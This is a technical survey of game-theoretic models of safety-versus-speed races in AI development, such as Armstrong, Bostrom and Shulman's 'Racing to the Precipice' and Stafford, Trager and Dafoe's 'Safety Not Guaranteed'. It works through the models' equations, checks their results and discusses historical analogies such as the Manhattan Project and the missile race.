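# Game-theoretic models of safety and speed in international AI races

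## The choice between safety and speed, and the first race models

Game-theoretic models of technology races describe rivals, usually states or companies, that compete to develop a powerful technology first and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger in these models is an accident or a loss of control over the technology that ends the race and harms every racer, whoever caused it. Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws on both that work and earlier models of AI competition. Much of the literature on shared disaster builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

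The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, faced a problem of this kind in the summer of 1942. The physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth, and wondered whether it could start a fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water that would spread around the planet. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, and further calculations then convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible. If such a reaction had been possible, a German test could have caused the same catastrophe as an American one, so American restraint alone would not have removed the danger.

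Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use the episode to illustrate a trade-off between safety and performance. They say that Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests, and that uncertainty about Germany's progress helped persuade it to choose speed. Ord's account gives less support to the claim that the project cut corners, because in it the physicists checked the danger at once. Germany had also surrendered two months before the first atomic test in July 1945. But wartime secrecy prevented review by anyone outside the project, which was a real loss because Los Alamos scientists could make serious mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

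### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, players weight each possible payoff by its probability and compare the average payoffs of their choices.

Armstrong and his co-authors set the payoff of a safe victory at 1 and that of a disaster at 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. Suppose the winner has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and e is 0.5. Winning is then worth 0.8 on average and losing 0.4. A team therefore gains 0.4 by coming first, which is e times the winner's safety level.

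An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, and it can be bad for everyone. Two teams of similar ability that both take full precautions would each win about half the time. If one team cuts its precautions slightly, it gets ahead, and the other responds with cuts of its own. This continues until the added risk of another cut would outweigh the improved chance of winning. The teams then have the same odds of winning as at the start, but disaster is more likely.

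### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

Each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. Once capabilities and safety levels are set, chance doesn't affect who wins, an assumption that Emery-Xu and colleagues later drop. The winner builds the technology, and disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

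The capability range, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is 0.2, a team that abandons all precautions beats any fully careful rival, however capable. When µ is 10, abandoning precautions seldom changes the order in which teams finish.

Take two teams, and suppose that neither knows any capability, its own included. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the AI research of their day, when organisations knew what resources they had and not how hard the task was. Both teams choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth e × s. The cut also makes the wins it would have had anyway more dangerous, at a cost of ε/2. The trimming stops where gain and loss balance, at es/µ = 1/2, which gives

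s = µ/(2e).

Here and in the other two cases, safety stops at 1 if the formula yields more.

Now let each team know its own capability, x, and not its rival's. Stronger teams can afford more care, so safety rises with x, say as s = kx. The stronger team still wins, which means that a team at x wins with probability x/µ. By trimming ε it overtakes rivals slightly stronger than itself. Those rivals spend part of their extra ability on safety, so the cut carries the team past a stretch of capabilities ε/(1 − k) long, more than ε. The gain is es × ε/((1 − k)µ) and the loss is ε × x/µ. They balance when ek = 1 − k, so k is 1/(e + 1) and

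s = x/(e + 1).

When both capabilities are public, everything turns on the gap between leader and laggard. To overtake, the laggard has to set its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. Say the gap is 0.3, e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The laggard can cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and win, which is worth 0.3, or it can stay behind and collect half of 0.6, which is also 0.3. It has no reason to jump. Any more caution from the leader would give it one. The general rule for the leader is

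s = gap/e.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recover the same rule from their own model in the limit where luck disappears.

### What knowledge does to the risk

The risk of disaster is the winner's value of 1 − s, averaged over all possible random pairs of capabilities. The results for two teams are as follows.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 3, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
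| Nothing | 1 − µ/(2e); zero once µ reaches 2e | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 1 − 2µ/(3(e + 1)) up to µ = e + 1; then (e + 1)²/(3µ²) | 67% | 56% | 15% |
| Both capabilities | 1 − µ/(3e) up to µ = e; then e/µ − e²/(3µ²) | 67% | 42% | 30% |

With µ and e both at 1, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose s = 0.5, for a risk of 50 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 2/3 (the higher of two random draws) and its safety is half of that, or 1/3 on average. If both capabilities are public, the gap between them averages 1/3, and so does the leader's safety. The risk is 67 per cent in each of the last two cases.

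Halving enmity to 0.5 makes teams that know neither capability completely safe, because the formula for s now reaches 1. Teams that know only their own capability still run a 56 per cent risk. Even the strongest possible team, at x = 1, chooses a safety level of only 0.67, since it cannot tell how far ahead it is. Publishing both capabilities lowers the risk to 42 per cent, because the gap exceeds 0.5 in a quarter of all races, and a leader who can see such a gap chooses complete safety.

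Raising µ to 3, with e back at 1, reverses the comparison. Under private information, any team with a capability of 2 or more plays fully safe, so there is danger only when both teams are below 2. This happens in 4/9 of races, and the average risk in those races is 1/3, so the overall risk is 15 per cent. Under public information, two strong teams with similar capabilities still cut corners, and the overall risk is 30 per cent.

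In this model, learning one's own capability never lowers the risk, but learning the rival's as well can leave it unchanged, cut it or double it, as the three pairs of figures show. The report's abstract therefore goes too far in stating that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in section 3.3 that public information can be safer than private when µ and e are both low. At e = 0.5, the two risk formulas cross at µ = 5/3. The model does contain an information hazard, meaning harm from people learning something true, but knowledge about rivals creates one only under some conditions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the version published in the journal *AI and Society*, keeps the claim in the abstract and adds a proviso about whether the results persist in more realistic models.

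Whatever the teams know, risk never rises when µ goes up or enmity goes down. The authors doubted that anyone could do much to raise µ, beyond steering research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage. They had more hope for reducing enmity, which rivals can do by sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

Merging also reduces the number of competitors. With n teams, the no-information safety level is µ/(en), so each additional team makes all teams less careful. At µ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent without information and from 67 to 83 per cent with public information.

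The exception is private information, under which each team's safety is x/(en − e + 1). Extra rivals again make each team less careful, but they also make it more likely that the winner is strong, and strong teams take fewer risks. Which effect is larger depends on µ. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent, while at µ = 5 it lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent. The authors considered this a weak argument for splitting teams up, because it would work only in very specific situations and the divided teams would have to forget what they knew of each other's capabilities.

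### Populations that learn by imitation

The analysis so far assumes that teams work out their best reply. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who copy whatever has worked well for others. Developers meet in pairs and race through many rounds towards a large prize. Safe developers bear a cost in each round. Unsafe ones avoid this cost and work v times as fast (the paper's symbol is s), but they risk a setback that wipes out all their gains. The probability of a setback is p for a developer who is never safe. Some developers are always safe, some never are, and others start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move.

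In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on v, how many times faster unsafe development is, and p, the probability that an unsafe winner loses the prize. Once p exceeds 1 − 1/v, the population as a whole does better if everyone develops safely, because the risk of losing the prize outweighs the benefit of getting it sooner. But imitation favours unsafe development until p reaches 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the entire prize. If v is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, developers end up choosing unsafe development even though it leaves them all worse off, and Han and colleagues see a case for regulation. Below 33 per cent, they think regulation would do harm.

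The Armstrong model has no counterpart to that last region. Arriving sooner has no value in it except for beating a rival, so full safety always gives the highest combined payoff. The disasters in the two models also differ. In the basic version of the Han model, a setback ruins only the unsafe player. A variant in which the careful opponent loses its gains as well gave similar results for short races, because a careful loser has earned almost nothing that a setback could take away. Such a loss is much milder than a catastrophe that destroys what the loser would otherwise have kept.

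Unsafe play is more likely with more competitors here too. With five developers at the same speed, imitation favours unsafe play until p reaches 94 per cent. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that unsafe play also depends on who competes with whom. It became much rarer in their simulations when a few developers had many connections and most had few.

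### Does safety always cost speed?

In the Armstrong model, every unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on a looser version of this trade-off, that racers sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage, and cites Armstrong and colleagues among those who have argued for it. But Armstrong and colleagues assumed the trade-off and offered no evidence of its size.

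Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that safer designs can reduce performance and that developers should measure the loss on realistic tasks, for instance by comparing systems that reason in a form humans can read with systems that do not. It adds that some design choices might improve both safety and performance. Buyers can also favour products that offer both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models a "safety tax" that grows with performance, gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the slide towards minimum safety is explicitly conditional on alignment work slowing the growth of capability.

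The premise that safety slows development is therefore not always true, though the models can work without it. Racers will take precautions that don't slow them down, or that help sell the product, without any prompting. The dilemma arises with the remaining precautions, which do slow them down. Customer demand is also a weaker safeguard against a shared disaster than against a bad car, because most of the people at risk from the disaster are not customers.

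### Can losing be worse than disaster?

Armstrong and colleagues note that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which would put e above 1, but they exclude that case. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same upper limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does too, since a safe loss is worth 1 − W and W cannot exceed 1.

For disasters on the scale Teller feared, the ceiling on e looks reasonable. Ord quotes Compton's recollection of his reaction to the ignition worry: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that implies an e far below 1. A person who would give up a nearly certain safe victory to avoid a small chance of extinction must place the enemy's victory close to winning on a scale that runs from winning to extinction. Even a terrible enemy's victory can sit there because extinction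 is so much worse. If the disaster were smaller, a rival's victory could look far worse by comparison.

Leaders may not reason as Compton did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers states that see coming second as infinitely bad, and concludes that they would rationally dismantle their safeguards to move faster. Extending the Armstrong derivations past e = 1 gives a more mixed result. With µ at 1 and e at 2, the risk rises to 75 per cent when teams know nothing about capabilities and to 78 per cent when each knows only its own. With public capabilities it stays at 67 per cent, because a laggard has already given up all its safety at e = 1. The leader can still keep a safety level equal to its lead, however bitter the rivalry. Public capabilities are then safer than ignorance, so the 2013 model's result that ignorance is safest also depends on capping e at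 1.

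## Enmity, the gap between leader and laggard, and safer technology

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level once and the race ends immediately. Governments also choose when to act, and one that waits may learn to use a new technology more safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies that choice in a race that unfolds over time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, hosts the working paper, and the public draft of November 2022 is labelled "preliminary". It does not seem to have appeared in a journal, since *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) still cites it as a technical report.

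In one of the paper's examples, from the Cold War, President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with him. He knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

### A race in which states can wait

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance α of moving up one level. Both states see both levels, and each then decides whether to wait or to attempt an implementation, which means building the technology and using it to gain a decisive advantage over the rival.

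A state at level 2 can implement the technology fully, using the strong version, or partially, using a weak version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can build only the weak version, and using it counts as full implementation because it is the limit of the state's knowledge. A full attempt causes a disaster with probability δ0, and a partial attempt does so with the smaller probability δ1. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause a disaster.

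Below level 3, an attempt can also fizzle, because the weapon doesn't work or the rival refuses to back down, and then the race continues. The strong version fizzles less often than the weak one. Let w be the chance that an attempt with the weak version ends the race, in victory or disaster (1 − σ1 in the paper). If both states make an attempt in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, or a coin toss decides the order if their versions are equal. The other state gets its turn only if the first attempt fizzles.

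Each player's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 if there is a disaster. These are the Armstrong payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity (e) means the same as before.

Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which states in the same position behave alike and respond only to current knowledge levels, not to past behaviour. When there are several, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results describe the best case and real rivals might do worse. In their calculations, the best and worst equilibria differed most when the temptation to cut corners was moderate, so that each state would hold back only if it expected the other to do the same.

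### When rivals stop waiting

Suppose both states are at level 2 and waiting. One will eventually master the technology and win safely. Each is equally likely to win, so waiting is worth −e/2.

Now let one state make a single partial attempt. It causes a disaster with probability δ1. With probability 1 − w the attempt fizzles, which puts the state back in a position worth −e/2. Otherwise it wins and gets 0. The attempt is therefore worth −δ1 − (1 − w)e/2, which beats waiting when

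e × w > 2δ1.

In the paper's main example of a gap between rivals, δ1 is 0.01 and w can be between 0.11 and 0.15. At w = 0.13, tied rivals stop waiting once enmity, e, exceeds about 0.15. Mild enmity is enough because a partial attempt wins twelve times as often as it causes a disaster.

A laggard at level 1 has much worse odds. It has to use the weak version at the limit of its knowledge, with a disaster risk of δ0, which is 0.11 in this example. Each attempt has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and only a 2 per cent chance of winning. To see when a laggard would accept such odds, suppose that research is very slow and the leader is already making partial attempts. If the laggard sits still, it will almost certainly lose, or suffer a disaster that the leader causes. Trying to win first is worthwhile when

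δ0 < δ1 + (w − δ1)e.

With the example's numbers, e must exceed 0.83. The paper sets the chance of progress at 1 per cent per period, so the laggard might catch up, which raises the threshold to about 0.86.

### The capable but frustrated laggard

The paper's second proposition compares the total risk of disaster when one state leads with the risk when both are at level 2. It applies if δ1 is low, δ0 is intermediate and research is either slow enough or fast enough. There are then three zones:

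- If e × w is at most 2δ1, everyone waits for mastery and there is no risk.
- Above that, up to a second threshold, a tie is riskier than a gap, because the laggard holds back until it catches up.
- Beyond the second threshold, a gap is riskier than a tie, because the laggard gambles on a technology that it barely understands.

The proposition ranks the two situations by risk, but the size of the difference varies greatly. In the example with w = 0.13, a tie carries a total risk of about 7 per cent once rivals stop waiting. A gap carries half that risk at first, while the leader also waits. But once e passes about 0.18, the leader starts making partial attempts, and the two risks become almost identical. Research is so slow in this example that one of these attempts usually settles the race, whether one state or both make them. At e = 0.9, where the laggard gambles, the risk is 44 per cent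 with a gap and still 7 per cent with a tie.

A laggard must therefore be both hostile and capable to be this dangerous. If its technology has too little chance of success, it gives up, however much it hates the leader. A laggard with more effective technology needs less hostility. With w at 0.5 and the same disaster risks, the threshold under the slow-research formula is about 0.2. The leader may also take more risk in response, since winning quickly removes the danger that the laggard will cause a disaster.

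Whether such laggards exist depends partly on the size of the disaster. An e of 0.9 is hard to believe if the disaster is human extinction, but more plausible for the smaller accidents that Stafford and colleagues also have in mind, such as criminals stealing a cyberweapon.

Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants online in a race of at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, but unsafe moves made the winner more likely to lose everything. Participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often. However, this finding came from an exploratory analysis, done after the results did not support the two hypotheses the researchers had preregistered.

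The effect of position was also fragile. When both players had just moved safely, being further ahead made an unsafe move less likely, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full specifications (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor. The experiment also imposed the setback only on the player who had taken the risk, so it didn't test how people behave when the risks they take also endanger their rival.

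### How safer technology can raise the risk

Risk compensation means taking bolder actions because each action has become safer. Stafford and colleagues show its effect by varying only δ0, the risk of a full attempt. In this second example, a partial attempt has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The weak version ends the race half the time and the strong version 95 per cent of the time. One state starts ahead, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of progress per period. Solving the model for these values gives the following totals.

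| Disaster risk of one full attempt (δ0) | Total risk at e = 0.3 | Total risk at e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% |

At e = 0.3, behaviour changes twice as δ0 rises. Below about 17 per cent, both states implement fully at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits, the leader implements partially, and both implement fully only if they draw level. Above about 20 per cent, both states wait while there is a gap and implement only partially if the laggard catches up. The leader can wait because it is no longer so dangerous for the laggard to catch up.

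Now suppose that researchers reduce δ0 from 25 to 15 per cent. Full attempts become attractive, and the total risk rises from 4 to 16 per cent. It would have stayed at 4 per cent if the states had not changed their behaviour, because neither was making full attempts. The paper includes a proof, in its first proposition, that the same pattern occurs between tied rivals if δ1 is low and w is intermediate. Total risk then rises with δ0 up to a threshold and drops to a constant level beyond it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a related result from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which low risk sustains racing and high risk rules it out.

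At e = 0.6, the same improvement cuts the total risk from 27 to 16 per cent. States this hostile already make full attempts at 25 per cent, so the improvement makes those attempts safer without provoking new ones. Their behaviour changes only at about 31 and 34 per cent. So safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, although greater enmity never lowers the total risk and often raises it.

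### When risk compensation fails to arise

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also worked with Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu on a separate model of the trade-off between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive web app, introduces it with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company and government. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before because companies have used the discovery to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk.

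This can't happen if companies are already at what the group calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then always reduce risk. The group also considers it "highly unlikely" that an improvement would raise total risk in practice, because in its model this requires two restrictive assumptions. The improvement must apply at all levels of performance, and a particular formula must determine who wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk rises more easily because states choose among only a few versions, so a small change in δ0 can change their behaviour a lot. A continuous range of versions would probably smooth the jumps in the table.

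Competition isn't necessary for the effect. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a single developer who chooses how powerful a system to deploy. Call its power C and the amount of safety work S, and let the probability of avoiding catastrophe be exp(−C/S). The developer's payoff is C + k if all goes well and 0 in a catastrophe, where k is the value of life without the technology. A little more power raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The two balance at

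C = S − k.

If k is 0, the developer increases power in step with safety and the chance of survival stays at 37 per cent. If k is 1, the developer deploys nothing until S exceeds 1, so survival is certain until then. The chance of survival then falls to 61 per cent at S = 2 and 47 per cent at S = 4.

The result changes if power has an upper limit. With a limit of 3, the developer reaches it at S = 4, and further safety work then always raises the chance of survival, to 69 per cent at S = 8 and 90 per cent at S = 30. Trammell compares this with aviation. Hardly anyone would fly in aircraft as dangerous as the first prototypes, so making them safer led to more flights and more crashes. Once flying was widespread, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight.

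Safety work backfires in this model only if developers are holding back a great deal for safety. One commenter on the post doubted that AI developers were doing so, or ever would. Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint in 2024 but expected more as systems became more powerful and dangerous. The commenter also argued that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are. Such agreement matters most when everyone is holding back, because the developer that thinks the risks are smallest is the most likely to press ahead.

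### Whether to share safety research

Based on their result, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold findings about powerful weapons until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have hesitated to field for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to deploy them while the remaining risk is still large. Trammell likewise favours work that benefits medium-capability systems more than the most powerful ones.

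The advice is hard to apply even within the model. Reducing δ0 from 25 to 15 per cent quadruples the total risk if e is 0.3 but cuts it by two-fifths if e is 0.6, and nobody can measure enmity that precisely. Waiting for a larger improvement would not always work either. At e = 0.3, making a full attempt as safe as a partial one would still leave a total risk of 5 per cent, up from the original 4.

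Making the weaker version safer can also increase the total risk. In the same example, with δ0 at 25 per cent, reducing δ1 from 5 to 4 per cent prompts the leader to stop waiting and raises the total risk from 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. The total stays above 3.7 per cent until δ1 falls to about 2.3 per cent. Secrecy also has a drawback when states are already using the dangerous version, because sharing safety findings would then reduce the risk straight away.

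### Other versions of the race

Stafford and colleagues tested whether their results hold when the model changes. In one variant, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. States then have no reason to act early just to prevent a rival's accident, but they still want to win, and both propositions still hold.

Another variant removes the safe third level, so full implementation remains dangerous however much a state knows. States then have less reason to wait, but the results are largely similar. Total risk still rises and then falls as δ0 increases, and a large gap is still more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when the laggard is hostile and capable.

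The propositions also hold with more than two racers. With three racers, one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the weak version is ineffective. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the weak version works well. Between these conditions, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either.

All these versions treat the speed of research as fixed and costless. The authors doubt that this matters much, because a state facing a ruinously expensive race would usually invest in another source of advantage. They consider it a crucial assumption that a state's chance of finishing doesn't depend on how far ahead or behind its rival is. If a race instead ended when one side fell so far behind that it gave up, they would expect the most corner-cutting near that point. The states also always know each other's level, so the model doesn't cover what happens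 when a laggard conceals its progress.

Stafford and colleagues warn against treating these results as a general case for other countries to manage the gap, whether by helping a frustrated laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard quits. Helping a laggard that is too weak to compete could make it capable enough to gamble, and a leader that expects to lose its advantage may rush to use it. They think it may be more effective to build institutions that foster trust, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying the most dangerous technologies. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, examines one use of rewards, a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

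## What rivals know about each other, and how much a small lead matters

The states in Stafford and colleagues' model always know how far along their rival is. Armstrong and colleagues allowed for secrecy, but in their model the slightest lead in performance guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep that 2013 set-up for two states but add luck, so the leader can lose. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example from the race for the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons, but Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, had already discovered that it would work and failed to apply it.

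### Adding luck

If a state's performance exceeds its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins about 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 88 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, any lead wins for certain and the 2013 model returns.

Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when they are improving something they already understand. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the article, says that decisiveness in AI would be high if progress came from running known algorithms on more computing power, and low if nobody knew which algorithms were needed.

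Luck makes corner-cutting less rewarding. Take two states that know they are equally capable. If one trims its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth e × s. The cost of the cut is ε/2, as in the 2013 model, so gain and loss balance at

s = 2/(me).

When e is 0.9, equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.11 at m = 20 and 0.44 at m = 5, and they take full precautions when m is below 2.2. In the 2013 model, the same two rivals would abandon safety altogether.

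### The three information cases with luck

When neither state knows any capability, its own included, both choose

s = µ/(2eD).

Here D is the leader's chance of winning minus the laggard's, averaged over all leads from 0 to µ. Luck makes D smaller, which makes both states more careful. Without luck, D is 1, which gives the older formula. In the article's main example, µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9. Both states are then completely safe until m reaches about 4.8, and the risk of disaster climbs towards 20 per cent as luck disappears.

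A state that knows only its own capability, x, takes more care the stronger it is. The article's formula is

s(x) = ∫F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e,

where F(c) is the chance that a state's capability plus its luck comes to less than c, and the integral covers every c up to x. Without luck this becomes x/(e + 1), as before.

When both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between them, with a simple formula only in the limit where luck plays no part. In that limit, the leader chooses a safety level of gap/e, as in the 2013 model, and the laggard chooses (1 − e) times the leader's level. With a gap of 0.3 and e at 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.2. The laggard cuts safety enough to almost match the leader's performance but still loses, and it would gain nothing by cutting further to win.

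When m is 10, the same two states choose 0.54 and 0.35. Both are more careful than in the limit, but the leader wins only three-quarters of races, so the less careful state sometimes builds the technology.

### Is it safer to know the rival's capability?

Learning a rival's capability can lead a state to choose more safety or less. Suppose e is 0.9, there is no luck, and each state knows only its own capability. A state with a capability of 1.3 chooses a safety level of 0.68. If it learns that its rival is at 0.3, it chooses complete safety. If it learns that its rival is also at 1.3, both states cut their safety to zero.

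Emery-Xu and colleagues report three main results:

- More decisive races are usually more dangerous. They prove this for the no-information and private cases. For the public case, they prove only that risk is higher without luck than in a near coin toss, and in their simulations it dips slightly once m passes 20.
- Having no information is never riskier than having private information.
- Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the main example, the switch comes at about m = 6.

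They attribute the switch to how fast states respond to luck. As m falls, a small edge no longer settles the race, so closely matched states quickly become more careful if they can see each other. States that can't see each other adjust more slowly, and risk-taking laggards win more often.

However, the formula for private information does not solve the game that the article describes. Suppose µ is almost zero, so that both states are certain to have the same capability. There is then nothing to learn, so all three cases should give the same answer. When e = 1, the formulas for no information and public information both give s = 2/m, but the one for private information gives 1.39/m. The proof adds luck to the rival's capability and then assumes the rival knows the total when it chooses its safety, although luck enters the game only after both states have chosen.

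This affects the main example. The table compares the risk of disaster that the article's formula gives for the private game with approximate results from solving that game directly.

| Decisiveness | No information | Private, article's formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

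The article's figures for private information, and its figures for public information at m = 4 and m = 7, follow from safety levels in Emery and colleagues, who misprint e as 0.2 beside those levels. When the error in the formula is corrected, private information is safer than public information at both levels of decisiveness, so the switch at m = 6 disappears.

Public information can still be safer in other cases, such as in the 2013 model when µ and e are both low, and a race with very little luck would give similar results. But the article does not establish its general rule that openness is safer unless the race is highly decisive. Its first two results are better supported, because the corrected risks still rise with m and having no information is still safest.

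The article makes a smaller error in its condition for when public information is riskier in a race without luck. It gives the condition as µ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e), but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give (e + 1)² instead of (e + 1)³, and the condition applies only if µ is at least e + 1. At e = 0.5, the threshold is therefore 1.67, not the 2.42 given by the printed formula. The condition does not apply to the main example, whose µ of 1.44 is almost exactly where the two risks are equal when e is 0.9.

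### When the loser can cause the disaster

So far only the winner's safety has mattered, but a losing state may also run dangerous tests or have a powerful system of its own by the time the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ.

In the no-information case, this multiplies the safety level by 1 − e(1 − γ), before the cap at 1. If both states count equally (γ = 0.5) and enmity, e, is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55. In the main example without luck, the risk rises from 20 to 56 per cent. States take less care because part of the benefit now comes when the rival has won, an outcome that a hostile state values very little. The risk also rises because losers tend to be weaker states that took fewer precautions. When enmity is lower, weak states have some reason to take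 more care because their choices matter even if they lose, but the overall risk still rises in the article's simulations.

The 2022 draft and the forum summary draw different lessons from this. The draft suggests that international regulation should take into account that laggards are more willing to cut corners. The summary instead recommends focusing on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This approach would do little about a weak state that can cause a disaster by itself.

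Greater enmity lowers safety, as in the 2013 model, and does more harm when the race is decisive or the loser contributes to the risk. Enmity also depends on the technology. Bitter rivals developing a slightly better fighter jet have little reason to take risks, because losing would do them little harm.

The article also considers regime type. It assumes that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to avoid military casualties. In the model, when an autocracy cuts corners, a democratic rival becomes less careful too, because the autocracy's victory would be less safe and losing would therefore be worse for the democracy. The mathematics shows only that races are safer when states fear disaster more. The casualty evidence doesn't settle whether democracies fear an AI or laboratory accident more than autocracies do.

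### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four cases of their own choosing.

| Case | Information | Gap with a capable leader | Risk, according to the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| Missile race | Private | Large | High |
| South African nuclear programme | Private | Small | Low |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

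The space race seems to be the best example of a state hurrying after it discovers that a race is close. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the United States that it had underestimated its rival. President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project. An American satellite test failed in December, and another succeeded in January. But a failed satellite launch doesn't endanger the other side, so we can learn little from this case about races that risk a shared disaster.

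In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The article attributes the American build-up to this fear and argues that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. But by 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and it still built more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind cannot explain that later expansion. The case also concerns the number of weapons built, while the model is about developing a new technology.

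South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. The article credits secrecy with avoiding a race. But it is hard to see which capable leader South Africa was close to, since both superpowers had been nuclear states for decades. South Africa also kept its weapons secret to avoid isolation or retaliation, motives that the model leaves out.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states such as Argentina and Brazil have not raced for nuclear weapons, although they have the technical ability to build them. They may have judged a race hopeless, as the model suggests. But treaty members also receive civilian nuclear technology, and they risk international retaliation if they pursue weapons. Those incentives alone could explain the restraint.

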